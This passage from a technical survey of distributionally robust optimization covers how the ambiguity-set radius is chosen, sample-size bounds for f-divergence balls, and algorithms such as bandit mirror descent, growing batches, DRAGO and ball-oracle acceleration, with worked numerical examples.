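The two sides are equal when every change is proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$. The adversary can make these changes only if no weight becomes negative, which requires

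$$\bar\ell-\min_i\ell_i\;\le\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\rho}}.$$

Under this condition the formula is exact. This derivation comes from Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*.

The condition explains why DRO behaves differently at small and large radii. At a radius of 0.000135, the identity holds if the smallest loss is at most 61 standard deviations below the mean. Almost any real data set satisfies this, so DRO amounts to ERM plus a small penalty on the spread of the losses. At a radius of 4.5, the smallest loss can be at most a third of a standard deviation below the mean. The ten-example data just meet this limit because nine of the losses are identical. With more varied losses, many examples get no weight, and the worst-case loss depends on the hardest examples.

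When the condition fails, the formula overstates the worst-case loss. Duchi and Namkoong show that the error is at most $2M\rho$ for losses with range $M$. This bound is $0.00027M$ at the small radius and $9M$ at the large one, where it is useless.

Before this link was known, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proposed minimising the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, but that objective is generally not convex, even when the loss is. For example, with the loss $|\theta-X|$ and $X$ equally likely to be $-2,-1,0,1$ or $2$, the standard deviation has several local minima in $\theta$. The objective can also fall when a model does worse on its easiest examples, because this narrows the spread of the losses. The adversary's weights are never negative, so the worst-case loss cannot fall when one example's loss rises, and it is convex whenever the loss is.

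### The radius for a confidence bound

For a single fixed model, the radius follows from the central limit theorem. In a large sample, the average training loss differs from the model's expected loss by a roughly normal error with standard deviation $s/\sqrt N$. The value $\bar\ell+1.645\,s/\sqrt N$ is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss in about 95% of samples. Setting it equal to $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$ gives

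$$\rho=\frac{1.645^2}{2N}\approx\frac{1.353}{N},$$

or 0.000135 for 10,000 examples.

In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) extend this result to choosing among many models. They prove that the smallest worst-case loss over all models is an upper confidence bound on the smallest expected loss that any model can achieve. If only one model is best, the coverage tends to 95% as $N$ grows. Their threshold is $2.706/N$ because their divergence is twice the one used here.

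If several models are equally good, the upper bound covers the true value less often. The procedure reports the lowest of several upper bounds, so it fails if any of them is too low. With two equally good models whose estimation errors are independent, coverage would fall from 95% to about 90%.

The method generalises Art Owen's empirical likelihood, which considers all reweightings of a sample with likelihood not too far below that of the uniform weights. The means under these reweightings form a confidence interval for the population mean. The set of reweightings is an $f$-divergence ball with $f(t)=-\log t+t-1$. Empirical likelihood needs no separate variance estimate, and if the losses are nonnegative, its interval never extends below zero, whereas an interval from the normal approximation can.

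Duchi and colleagues show that other smooth divergences give the same coverage. When the radius is tiny, every likelihood ratio is close to 1, where any smooth $f$ is approximately $\frac12f''(1)(t-1)^2$ once its slope at 1 is set to zero. All the Cressie–Read functions have $f''(1)=1$, so a radius of $1.353/N$ works for chi-squared, KL and the rest of the family. The choice of $f$ matters only when the radius is large enough to let the ratios move far from 1.

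These results assume independent examples. In a time series, neighbouring examples often resemble each other, so the standard error of the average is larger than $s/\sqrt N$. If the dependence doubles the variance of the average, the coverage of a two-sided 95% interval falls to about 83%. As one remedy, Duchi and colleagues split the series into consecutive blocks, compute an upper bound from each block, and use the spread of those bounds to set the final margin.

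A finite-sample guarantee also needs a larger radius, because training compares many models and may select one whose loss the sample happens to underestimate. For linear models with $d$ parameters, Duchi and Namkoong's bound on the expected loss of the selected model requires a radius of order $d\log N/N$ and includes a correction proportional to the radius.

### Whether a small radius gives a better model

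A confidence bound is useful even if DRO selects a model no better than the one ERM would select. The bound does not establish whether DRO finds a better model for the original population.

Let $R(\theta)$ be a model's expected loss, and suppose all losses lie between 0 and $M$. With a radius of order $d\log N/N$, Duchi and Namkoong prove that with high probability the robust model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

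$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\Big\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta;Z))}\Big\}+11M\rho.$$

A typical bound for ERM has $M$ times the expected loss of the best model in place of the variance. The variance never exceeds that product and can be much smaller. For example, if $M=1$ and the best model's loss has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.03, the variance is 0.0009 while the product is 0.3. Ignoring constants, the square-root term is then about 18 times smaller in the robust bound.

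A smaller upper bound does not prove that the model is better, so Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem, which they concede is somewhat contrived, where the robust model does better. ERM's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least order $1/\sqrt N$, while the robust model's exceeds it by at most order $\log N/N$. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.0009 at 10,000 examples. They also describe classical estimation problems with a correctly specified model, where ERM does better because the robust estimate has an extra bias. In their classification experiments, the robust models did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

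In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lam and Wang (2026) derive a general limit on such gains. They study methods that adjust the ERM solution, including DRO, regularisation and transfer learning. They measure performance by excess risk, the expected loss of the selected model minus the lowest achievable expected loss. A method achieves a first-order improvement if the ratio of its excess risk to ERM's tends to a constant below 1 as $N$ grows.

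Under their regularity conditions, this happens only if the method uses correct additional information about the problem, that information satisfies a geometric condition they call non-orthogonality, and the adjustment does not shrink as $N$ grows. A radius of order $1/N$ does not meet the last requirement, so any gain over ERM becomes negligible in large samples. The contrived example does not contradict this result, because the regularity conditions exclude problems where one method converges at a faster rate than the other.

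Whether chi-squared DRO improves on ERM in linear regression depends on the distribution of the data. According to Lam and Wang, it can give a first-order improvement for least squares if the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, but not if they are normal. With absolute error as the loss, it can give a first-order improvement for normal data but not for Laplace data. In the two cases without an improvement, ERM is already the maximum likelihood method.

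Chi-squared weighting helps when absolute error is used as the loss on normal data because the weights grow linearly with the loss. The reweighted absolute error then acts partly like squared error, which is the efficient loss for normal data. But for least squares with Laplace errors, extra weight on large errors makes the estimate noisier, according to the standard variance calculation. An improvement there seems to require moving weight towards the examples with small losses, which is the opposite of what a worst-case adversary does.

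A fixed radius does not always bias such regressions. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) show that if a linear model is correct and its errors are symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimise both the average loss and the worst-case loss.

### How much data a fixed radius needs

With a fixed radius, the target is the worst-case loss over a ball around the population, and the training set supplies only a ball around the sample. The 2018 paper by Duchi and Namkoong bounds the difference for the Cressie–Read divergences with $k>1$. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and $M$, the two worst-case losses differ, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, by at most

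$$10\,N^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}\;c^2M\,\max\!\Big(\frac{c}{c-1},\,2\Big)\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\log N}\Big),$$

where $k_*=k/(k-1)$ and $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. A similar bound, with larger constants and a term for the complexity of the model class, applies to the model that minimises the sample worst-case loss.

The chi-squared divergence has $k=2$, so $k_*=2$ and the error is of order $N^{-1/2}$, as for an ordinary average. With $k=1.5$, $k_*=3$ and the error falls more slowly, at order $N^{-1/3}$.

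| $k$ | $k_*$ | Order of the error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | $N^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 5 | $N^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much |

These figures ignore logarithms. Raising $k$ above 2 does not improve the rate, because ordinary sampling noise already produces an error of order $N^{-1/2}$.

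The bound is useful for studying rates but not for estimating the error in a particular data set. For the chi-squared divergence with a radius of 4.5, losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and $t=3$, the bound is about 10, although no loss can exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 only at about 190 million examples.

Duchi and Namkoong nevertheless prove that no estimator can improve on the slow rates for small $k$, in their dependence on $N$, by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a loss that is usually 0 but equals $M$ with a small probability $p$. The adversary can make this rare event much more likely, so the event can contribute heavily to the worst-case loss even though it hardly affects the average loss.

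If $p=1/N$, a sample of $N$ examples has about a 37% chance of containing no such event. Every training loss is then zero, so the sample worst-case loss is zero for any radius. No other estimator can reliably correct this, because a population where the event never happens produces the same sample.

The resulting error depends on how much the adversary can raise the event's probability. The table below extends the earlier comparison, which covered 1% of the population, to rarer events. It gives the true worst-case loss for $M=1$ and $p=1/N$, with each ball just large enough to cover a group that makes up 10% of the population.

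| $N$ | CVaR, level 0.1 | Chi-squared, radius 4.5 | $k=1.5$, radius 2.88 | KL, radius 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.20 |

An event that a sample of a million examples misses more than a third of the time can account for a worst-case loss of 0.20 under KL, compared with 0.003 under chi-squared. Using a divergence that protects against more extreme reweighting therefore requires data on rarer events.

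The worst-case loss computed from a sample also tends to be too low. In the dual form, this loss is the minimum over multipliers of an average over examples. Multipliers fitted to each sample give a value that is, on average, no higher than multipliers chosen once for the population, so the expected sample worst-case loss is never above the true one.

These rates are for the worst-case population, and many populations are easier. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that the estimated parameters approach the best ones at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$ if the dual objective is smooth and curved around a unique solution and the losses have enough finite moments. Under these conditions, users can also compute confidence intervals for the parameters. However, users cannot tell from a sample without rare, high-loss events whether the population contains them.

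### When no amount of data is enough

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, asks which divergences allow a sample size that works for every population. A φ-divergence is the same as an f-divergence, and sample average approximation means replacing the population with the training sample. The results apply to the worst-case loss of one fixed model, and Li leaves open how to extend them to choosing among models.

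Whether one sample size is enough for all populations with bounded losses depends on how fast $f(t)$ grows relative to $t$. It is enough if $f(t)/t$ tends to infinity. If $f(t)/t$ stays bounded, then for any sample size there is a population where every estimator has at least a one in four chance of a substantial error.

For losses between $-B$ and $B$ and a target error of $\epsilon$, Li obtains the following sample sizes, up to constants and logarithms.

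| Ambiguity set | Examples sufficient for every population |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $B^2/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ |
| Cressie–Read, $k>1$ | $(B/\epsilon)^{\max(2,\,k_*)}$ |
| KL | $(B/\epsilon)^2\,e^{4\rho B/\epsilon}$ |
| Total variation, Hellinger distance, Cressie–Read with $k<1$ | No finite number |

For chi-squared, the order is $(B/\epsilon)^2$, which agrees with the rate Duchi and Namkoong found. The exponential in the KL row matches the last column of the previous table, where the error falls only about as fast as $1/\log N$. Li also proves a lower bound that is exponential in $\rho B/\epsilon$. However, the constants in the two exponents differ considerably, so the results show that the dependence is exponential but don't give a usable sample size for KL.

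Total variation illustrates how slow growth of $f$ can make the worst-case loss hard to estimate from data. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the probability onto any event that has positive probability, however rare. If a loss of 1 occurs once in a billion cases and all other losses are 0, the worst-case loss is about 0.1. If the loss of 1 never occurs, the worst-case loss is 0. A sample of practical size cannot distinguish these two populations.

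This problem disappears if the ball may also contain distributions that put mass on outcomes with zero probability in the population. The adversary can then use the high-loss outcome in both cases, so the learner doesn't need to determine whether it ever occurs. Li shows that a sample size independent of the population is again possible under this broader definition.

The divergence behind empirical likelihood, which Li lists as Burg entropy, also belongs to the slow-growing group. At a fixed radius of 0.5, its adversary can raise any positive probability, however small, to about 39%. Yet the same divergence gives valid confidence intervals when the radius shrinks like $1/N$. Good results with one kind of radius, fixed or shrinking, are therefore no evidence that a divergence suits the other.

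### Setting the radius in practice

For a confidence bound, the required confidence level and the sample size determine the radius. There is no comparable rule for protecting against a shift, because the training data do not show how the population will change. If a practitioner knows what share of the population the smallest group that matters makes up, that share gives a radius, but this radius may be far from the one that works best.

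The radius needed to cover a group of a given size was too small in one experiment in the 2018 paper by Duchi and Namkoong and too large in another. They first trained chi-squared models on images of digits, 90% handwritten and 10% typed. A radius of 4.5 covers a 10% group, yet a radius of 50 cut the error on typed digits from 2.1% under ERM to 0.61%. Across all the mixtures they tried, robust training reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. They also trained classifiers for 120 dog breeds with equal numbers of images. Covering a single breed would take a radius of 59.5, but accuracy on the breeds where ERM was least accurate improved only up to a radius of 10 and then declined.

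Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an important open question and offer two heuristics. Both use differences within the available data as a stand-in for the unknown shift.

The simpler heuristic splits the validation data by outcome:

1. Sort the training examples by the outcome $Y$ and divide them into five groups of equal size.
2. Hold out 20% of each group and combine the remaining 80% into one training set.
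3. Train a model for every candidate pair of $\rho$ and $k$.
4. Measure each model's loss on the five held-out sets, and select the pair whose highest loss is lowest.

The other heuristic needs a small extra sample from a group on which the model performs worse than average, though not necessarily the group on which it performs worst. The practitioner trains the same candidates and selects the pair with the lowest loss on this sample.

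Duchi and Namkoong tested both on simulated regressions with 1,000 training examples. When the population consisted of two groups, with shares of 90% and 10%, splitting by outcome lowered the minority's loss and worsened average performance very little. A harder simulation had a continuum of groups, numbered from 0 to 1, and the aim was to do well on group 0. The extra sample had 100 examples from group 0.5. Selecting $\rho$ and $k$ on this sample gave good results for group 0 and reduced average performance only a little, while splitting by outcome was somewhat conservative.

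The second simulation is an easier test than it sounds. Although group 0 never appears in the training data, about 7% of the examples under the stated distribution come from groups numbered below 0.1, which follow almost the same rule. The simulation therefore shows that a sample from a moderately different group can guide the choice when the training set already contains similar examples, but it does not test a truly rare group.

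Neither heuristic guarantees good performance on the group that matters. The formal guarantee covers only distributions inside the selected ball, and the future population may lie outside it. Splitting by outcome can also miss a group on which the model performs badly. If the group's outcomes are distributed like everyone else's but depend differently on the inputs, its members spread evenly over the five held-out sets, where their high losses are averaged with the lower losses of others.

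Small validation sets give noisy loss estimates. With 1,000 examples, each of the five held-out sets has 40, so the standard error of its average loss is about 16% of the standard deviation of the losses. An extra sample of 100 reduces this to 10%, but someone must first identify a badly served group and collect labelled data from it, which gives up part of the advantage of a method that needs no group labels.

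## Algorithms for a fixed training set

For a fixed training set and a convex loss, the simplest algorithm is the full-batch subgradient method. At every step it recomputes the worst-case weights and moves the model a short distance against the weighted average of the gradients. (A subgradient plays the role of the gradient at points where a function has a kink.)

Let $R$ be the width of the region that contains the parameters, and $G$ the fastest rate at which any example's loss can change as the parameters move. The method brings the worst-case loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after order $(GR/\epsilon)^2$ steps. With $GR=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a million examples, that is 10,000 steps and $10^{10}$ gradients, whereas SGD needs about $10^4$ gradients for ERM. The method can skip the gradients of examples with zero weight, which are about 90% of the examples for CVaR at level 0.1, but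 it must still compute every loss.

Sampling alone does not avoid this computation. If an algorithm draws example $i$ uniformly, then $Nq_i\nabla\ell_i$ is on average the correct gradient. However, *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) points out that the weight $q_i$ depends on all $N$ losses, so one such draw takes as much computation as a full pass.

### Why stochastic gradients on the dual form fail

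The dual form seems to solve this problem, because it is an average over examples. An algorithm could draw one example and take gradient steps in $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together. For a drawn example with loss $\ell_i$, let $r_i=(f^*)'((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda)$. The three gradients are

$$r_i\nabla\ell_i\ \text{ for }\theta,\qquad 1-r_i\ \text{ for }\eta,\qquad \rho-f(r_i)\ \text{ for }\lambda.$$

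$r_i$ is the example's likelihood ratio at the optimal multipliers, but at other values of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ it can be far larger than any ratio the ball allows.

In the ten-example data with a chi-squared radius of 0.5, the optimal multipliers for the first model are $\lambda=0.54$ and $\eta=0.38$. At these values, the gradient for $\lambda$ is $-4$ if the algorithm draws the tenth example and 0.44 otherwise, which averages to zero. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.054, the tenth example has $r=31$ and a gradient of $-449.5$, while the other nine have a gradient of zero. The variance of the gradient rises from about 1.8 to about 18,000. With a step size of 0.01, drawing the tenth example then raises $\lambda$ to 4.5, more than eight times its optimal value, while drawing any other example leaves it unchanged. The problem is much worse with KL, because $r$ is exponential in $1/\lambda$. At the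 same multipliers, the tenth example would have $r=e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$.

Keeping $\lambda$ away from zero does not work in general, because the optimal $\lambda$ may be close to zero. For chi-squared, if no weight reaches zero, the optimal $\lambda$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, so it shrinks as training makes the losses more equal. Namkoong and Duchi tried SGD on this problem in extensive simulations, including versions with a lower bound on $\lambda$ that shrank over time, and every version failed. The penalised version is easier in this respect because $\lambda$ stays fixed.

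### DRO as a game between a model and a set of weights

Namkoong and Duchi keep the weights explicit and treat training as a two-player game. One player adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. Starting from uniform weights, each round has four steps:

1. Draw one example $I$ at random, using the current weights $q$ as probabilities.
2. Estimate the vector of losses. The estimate is $\ell_I/q_I$ for the drawn example and zero for all the others.
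3. Raise the drawn example's weight in proportion to this estimate, then move the weights back to the nearest point in the ball.
4. Take a gradient step on the drawn example's loss to update the model.

Dividing by $q_I$ corrects for the unequal chances of drawing each example. With uniform weights on the ten-example data, the tenth example's estimated loss is $2.0/0.1=20$ with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so it averages 2.0, the true loss. The model update doesn't need this correction because hard examples are already drawn more often.

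Both updates use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent with a measure of distance suited to the constraint set. For KL, the weight update multiplies each weight by an exponential of its estimated loss. Namkoong and Duchi call the method bandit mirror descent because it resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler sees only the payoff of the slot machine just played.

Small weights make the loss estimates noisy. An example with weight 0.001 and loss 2.0, for instance, gets an estimated loss of 2,000 when it is drawn. For KL, the mirror step controls this noise. For chi-squared, Namkoong and Duchi keep every weight at or above $\delta/N$ and drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1, normalising them only to draw an example. The error bound then grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

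### How many rounds the game needs

Let $\bar\theta$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of the models and weights over $T$ rounds, and let $(\theta^\star,q^\star)$ be a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Namkoong and Duchi split the remaining error into two regrets, which measure how much worse each player did than with its best fixed choice:

$$T\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i q_i^\star\ell_i(\bar\theta)-\sum_i\bar q_i\ell_i(\theta^\star)\Big]\;\le\;\underbrace{\text{model regret}}_{\text{order }GR\sqrt T}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{weight regret}}_{\text{order }\sqrt{\rho_0T}}.$$

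The model regret is the same as for SGD on an ordinary average. The weight regret depends on $\rho_0$, where the ball has radius $\rho_0/N$. Dividing by $T$ and setting the result equal to $\epsilon$ gives a bound of order

$$\frac{G^2R^2+\rho_0}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds, with one gradient in each. The left side of the inequality uses the fixed weights $q^\star$. It can therefore be smaller than the gap in the worst-case loss of $\bar\theta$, whose own worst weights may differ from $q^\star$.

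If $\rho_0$ is constant, the number of rounds does not depend on the size of the data set, even though the adversary controls $N$ weights and sees only one loss per round. The reason is that a ball of radius $\rho_0/N$ keeps the weights close to their starting point. At a fixed radius $\rho$, however, $\rho_0=N\rho$, and the bound becomes $(G^2R^2+N\rho)/\epsilon^2$. With 10,000 examples and $GR=1$, the numerator is about 2.4 at the confidence-bound radius of 0.000135. At a radius of 4.5 it is about 45,000, which is larger than the full-batch method's 10,000. Carmon and Hausler describe the algorithm as suitable for chi-squared radii well below $1/N$.

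### Updating all the weights in logarithmic time

For chi-squared, Step 3 can preserve the saving even though returning to the ball changes every weight, because the same rule applies to all of them. The rule multiplies each weight by a common factor, adds a common constant, and raises any weight that falls below the floor to the floor.

Namkoong and Duchi therefore store the weights in a balanced binary search tree, together with the shared factor and constant. Each node also holds the number, sum and sum of squares of the weights below it. These totals are enough to test whether a candidate factor puts the weights on the boundary of the ball, so the algorithm can find the right factor by bisection without visiting every weight. A round then takes one gradient computation plus order $\log N$ operations, and a balanced tree for 700,000 examples has about 20 levels.

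The algorithm was compared with two others on synthetic data with 2,000 examples and 500 features, with 10% of the labels flipped. An interior-point solver applied to the dual form found accurate solutions but scaled poorly with the number of examples and features. Full gradient descent, with bisection for the weights, did quite well at this size.

The largest test used the Reuters collection of news articles, with 723,969 training documents and 47,236 features. The game quickly reached a relative error of about 2%, but full gradient descent eventually found a better solution. This is typical because sampling noise slows the last stage of training in stochastic methods. The Adult data set has 32,561 training examples, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds \$50,000. On this data set, the robust objective gave an upper bound on the test loss, as expected from the theory.

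All these experiments used very small radii. On Reuters the radius was $50/N$, or about 0.00007. On the other data sets it was $2.706/N$, which Namkoong and Duchi intended as a 95% confidence bound. Their chi-squared divergence includes the factor $\frac12$, so by the variance formula, this radius corresponds to a margin of 2.33 standard errors, or about 99% coverage. The experiments do not test the fixed radii needed when the population changes.

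### Batches that grow until they cover the data

Ghosh and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid a separate update for the weights. Each step draws a batch of $M$ examples, finds the worst-case weights within the batch, and takes a gradient step with those weights. The worst case within a batch differs systematically from the worst case over the whole data set, and averaging many small batches does not remove this bias. They therefore multiply the batch size by a constant factor at every step until the batch is the whole data set, then continue with full gradients.

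The early steps take little computation. If the batch starts at 100 examples and doubles each step, the 14th step uses 819,200 examples, and the 14 steps together process 1.6 million. With a million training examples, this is less computation than two full-batch steps. Ghosh and colleagues prove that slower growth is inefficient when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For such losses, full-gradient steps shrink the error by a constant factor each time, but the sampling error from a slowly growing batch falls more slowly.

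The algorithm samples without replacement and slightly enlarges the radius for small batches. The squared bias of the gradient is then of order $(1/M-1/N)^{1-\delta}$ for a small $\delta$, which is zero when $M=N$. Sampling without replacement is preferable because a batch of size $N$ then contains every example, whereas $N$ draws with replacement contain only about 63% of them. The 63% figure contradicts the defense given by Ghosh and colleagues, who state that $M$ draws with replacement contain only about $\log M$ distinct examples.

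Growing batches did better than full gradients at all three radii tested, in 20 runs each on the Adult data set and on 5,830 protein sequences labeled by whether an HIV enzyme cuts them. The results were best at the smallest radius, 0.1, and became somewhat unstable as the radius grew. The theory also assumes a radius well below 1. Once the batch includes the whole data set, each step requires a full pass over the data, so growing batches reduce computation only early in training.

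### DRAGO: removing the noise from the gradients

Computing a highly accurate solution requires gradient estimates whose noise disappears as the model converges. DRAGO produces such estimates for the penalised version of DRO with an added term $\frac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$, which makes the objective strongly convex in the parameters.

The algorithm keeps a table with each example's loss, weight and gradient from a recent step. Write $\hat q_i$ and $\hat g_i$ for the stored weight and gradient. To estimate the current gradient, DRAGO draws a random block $B$ of $b$ examples and computes, in slightly simplified form,

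$$\sum_{i=1}^N\hat q_i\hat g_i\;+\;\frac Nb\sum_{i\in B}\big(q_i\nabla\ell_i-\hat q_i\hat g_i\big).$$

The first sum is out of date but contains no sampling noise. The second corrects it using fresh gradients from the block, and the correction is exact on average over all possible blocks. Only the differences between fresh and stored values contribute noise. If an example's weighted gradient has moved from 0.50 to 0.51, the noise comes from the change of 0.01, not the full 0.51. These differences go to zero as training converges, so the algorithm, unlike SGD, does not need to shrink its steps. This technique, called variance reduction, was already common in ERM. DRAGO applies it to the losses that determine the weights as well as to the gradients.

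DRAGO keeps the table from becoming too old by refreshing one block per step in a fixed rotation, so no entry is older than about $N/b$ steps. The model update also penalizes distance from the models of those recent steps. In the proof, this penalty cancels the error from stale entries.

Mehta and colleagues assume that every loss is convex, that its slope is at most $G$, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. Both $\mu$ and the price of divergence must be positive. They scale this price differently from $\lambda$: for chi-squared, their $\nu$ equals $\lambda N$. After this conversion, with blocks of one example, the gradient complexity is of order

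$$\Big(N+\frac{\kappa L}{\mu}+N\,\frac{G}{\sqrt{\mu\lambda}}\Big)\log\frac1\epsilon,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest likelihood ratio in the ambiguity set. This is a linear rate: each additional correct digit costs the same amount of computation. Of two earlier variance-reduced methods for DRO, LSVRG has such a rate only if the price of divergence is large enough. Prospect has one at any positive price, but its bound is much larger when the price is low.

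Full-batch gradient descent also converges linearly on this problem, because the penalty smooths the worst-case loss. Its bound contains the term $G^2/(\mu\lambda)$, whereas DRAGO's contains the square root of that term. If $G^2/(\mu\lambda)=10{,}000$, DRAGO's term is 100 times smaller.

$\kappa$ depends on the ambiguity set. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, it is at most $1/\alpha$. Mehta and colleagues also give a constant bound for chi-squared balls whose radius shrinks like $1/N$. If the radius is fixed instead, $\kappa$ is $1+\sqrt{2\rho(N-1)}$, as long as the ball is small enough that the other examples keep some weight. This is 4 for the earlier ten examples at radius 0.5, and 301 for 10,000 examples at radius 4.5. With a penalty and no ball, $\kappa$ can be as large as $N$.

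Small blocks reduce the number of gradient evaluations, but every step also updates all $N$ weights. For a model with $d$ parameters, computing the gradients for a block of $N/d$ examples takes about as much work as updating the weights. On a data set of 7,654 power-plant readings with four features, such a block has almost 2,000 examples. With this block size, the algorithm computed many gradients but had the shortest or nearly the shortest running time on all six regression data sets in the paper. On one data set, it reduced the optimality gap to $10^{-7}$ of its initial value in under a second, while LSVRG reduced it only to $10^{-2}$.

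In a harder test, Mehta and colleagues classified short texts by emotion, using 8,000 training examples and penalties as small as 0.001. After four seconds, DRAGO's relative gap was close to $10^{-5}$, and the gaps for SGD and LSVRG were 100 to 1,000 times larger. These experiments all used linear models and at most 8,000 training examples, so they do not show how DRAGO performs on data the size of Reuters.

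### Ball-oracle acceleration

Carmon and Hausler handle a hard radius of any size and losses with kinks, which DRAGO's assumptions exclude. Their method relies on the worst-case weights changing little while the model's parameters stay within a small region. The "ball" in the method's name is this region, not the ambiguity set.

The algorithm picks a centre, computes all $N$ losses there, and finds the corresponding weights. It then minimises the objective within a distance of $\epsilon/(2G\log N)$ from the centre, sampling examples according to these weights. To correct for this sampling, it scales each gradient by the ratio of the example's weight at the current parameters and multiplier to its weight at the centre. For a general divergence this ratio can be unbounded, for instance when an example had almost no weight at the centre.

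The algorithm adds a small KL penalty, which changes the worst-case loss by at most $\epsilon/2$ and prevents any weight from changing too quickly as its loss changes. Carmon and Hausler also prove that the optimal $\eta$ never moves by more than the largest change in any loss. Within the region, the loss and $\eta$ can therefore each change the weight by at most a factor of $e$, so the correction factor is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. This bound lets the algorithm compute stochastic gradients of bounded size without a new pass over the data. It also avoids the instability of the dual form, because $\eta$ starts at its exact value and stays near it. For a hard radius, an outer search finds $\lambda$ by solving a small number of penalised problems.

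Each new centre requires a pass over the data, so using fewer centres reduces computation. Moving in a straight line across a parameter region of width $R$ in steps of length $r$ would take $R/r$ centres. An acceleration scheme that chooses the centres using momentum from earlier moves reduces this to about $(R/r)^{2/3}$. With $GR=1$, a million examples and $\epsilon=0.01$, the accelerated scheme needs about 200 centres, compared with 10,000 passes for the subgradient method.

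The table gives the resulting orders with $GR=1$ and logarithms omitted.

| Algorithm | Loss and gradient evaluations | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch subgradient | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | Convex losses |
| Bandit mirror descent | $(1+N\rho)\,\epsilon^{-2}$ | Bounded convex losses |
| Accelerated gradient on a smoothed objective | $N\epsilon^{-1}$ | Gradients change at a rate of order $1/\epsilon$ or less |
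| Ball-oracle acceleration | $N\epsilon^{-2/3}+\epsilon^{-2}$ | Convex losses |
| Ball-oracle acceleration, smooth losses | $N\epsilon^{-2/3}+\sqrt N\epsilon^{-1}$ | Gradients change at a rate of order $1/\epsilon$ or less |

The DRAGO paper lists $N^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt N$ in its version of the last row, but the exponent $3/4$ comes from Carmon and Hausler's result for problems with labelled groups.

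Ball-oracle acceleration looks faster when logarithms are omitted from its bound. The full bound multiplies $N\epsilon^{-2/3}$ by $\log^{11/3}(N/\epsilon)$, which is about 44,000 for a million examples and $\epsilon=0.01$. Before logarithms, the improvement over the subgradient method is a factor of $\epsilon^{-4/3}$, or 464. If the unspecified constants are all 1, the new bound becomes smaller than the subgradient bound only at an accuracy between 0.001 and 0.0001. The result establishes how the computation grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but it does not show that the algorithm is faster at the accuracies common in machine learning.

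### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Efficient Methods for Min-Max Optimization with Dual-Linear Coupling* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2025) generalises DRAGO by replacing its fixed rotation with random updates and drawing some examples more often than others. The resulting bounds depend on each example's slope and smoothness, not only on the largest values in the data. In a linear model, an example's slope is proportional to the length of its feature vector, so a few examples with unusually long feature vectors can make the largest slope unrepresentative. If 999 examples have a maximum slope of 1 and one has a maximum slope of 100, then $N$ times the largest value is 100,000, while the maximum slopes sum to 1,099.

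The new analysis also covers problems where $\mu$ or the penalty is zero. The dependence on accuracy is $\log(1/\epsilon)$ when both are positive, $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ when only $\mu$ is positive, and $1/\epsilon$ when neither is. A hard radius without a penalty falls under the last two cases. In the $1/\epsilon$ case, the algorithm improves on earlier general-purpose methods by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$. Larger gains, up to a factor of $N$, require weights that can vary independently, which is impossible in DRO because the weights must sum to 1.

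For KL penalties, *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) uses full passes over the data. Its algorithm, optimistic mirror-prox, converges linearly, and its complexity scales as $N$ times a condition number, which measures how unevenly the objective curves. DRAGO's bound can contain an extra factor of $\sqrt N$ for KL, because the conversion $\nu=\lambda N$ holds for chi-squared but not for KL. The two condition numbers are defined differently, so neither bound is always smaller. The full-pass method saves memory because it doesn't store a table of past values, which could be far larger than the model itself when the model has many parameters.

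Neither result removes the dependence on $N$, and for the largest ambiguity sets no algorithm can. When the ball allows all the weight to go to one example, DRO minimises the largest loss in the data. Carmon and Hausler's rate is optimal for that problem up to logarithmic factors. *Sampled-Max Subgradient Method for Convex Finite-Max Optimization* (2026) adds a lower bound on the number of loss evaluations, which grows in proportion to $N$ even with unlimited gradient computations. If a single example among a million determines the worst case, an algorithm has to examine a large share of the losses to find it. A smaller ambiguity set limits the weight any single example can receive, so an algorithm can estimate the worst case from a sample.

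## Gradient estimates whose cost does not grow with the data

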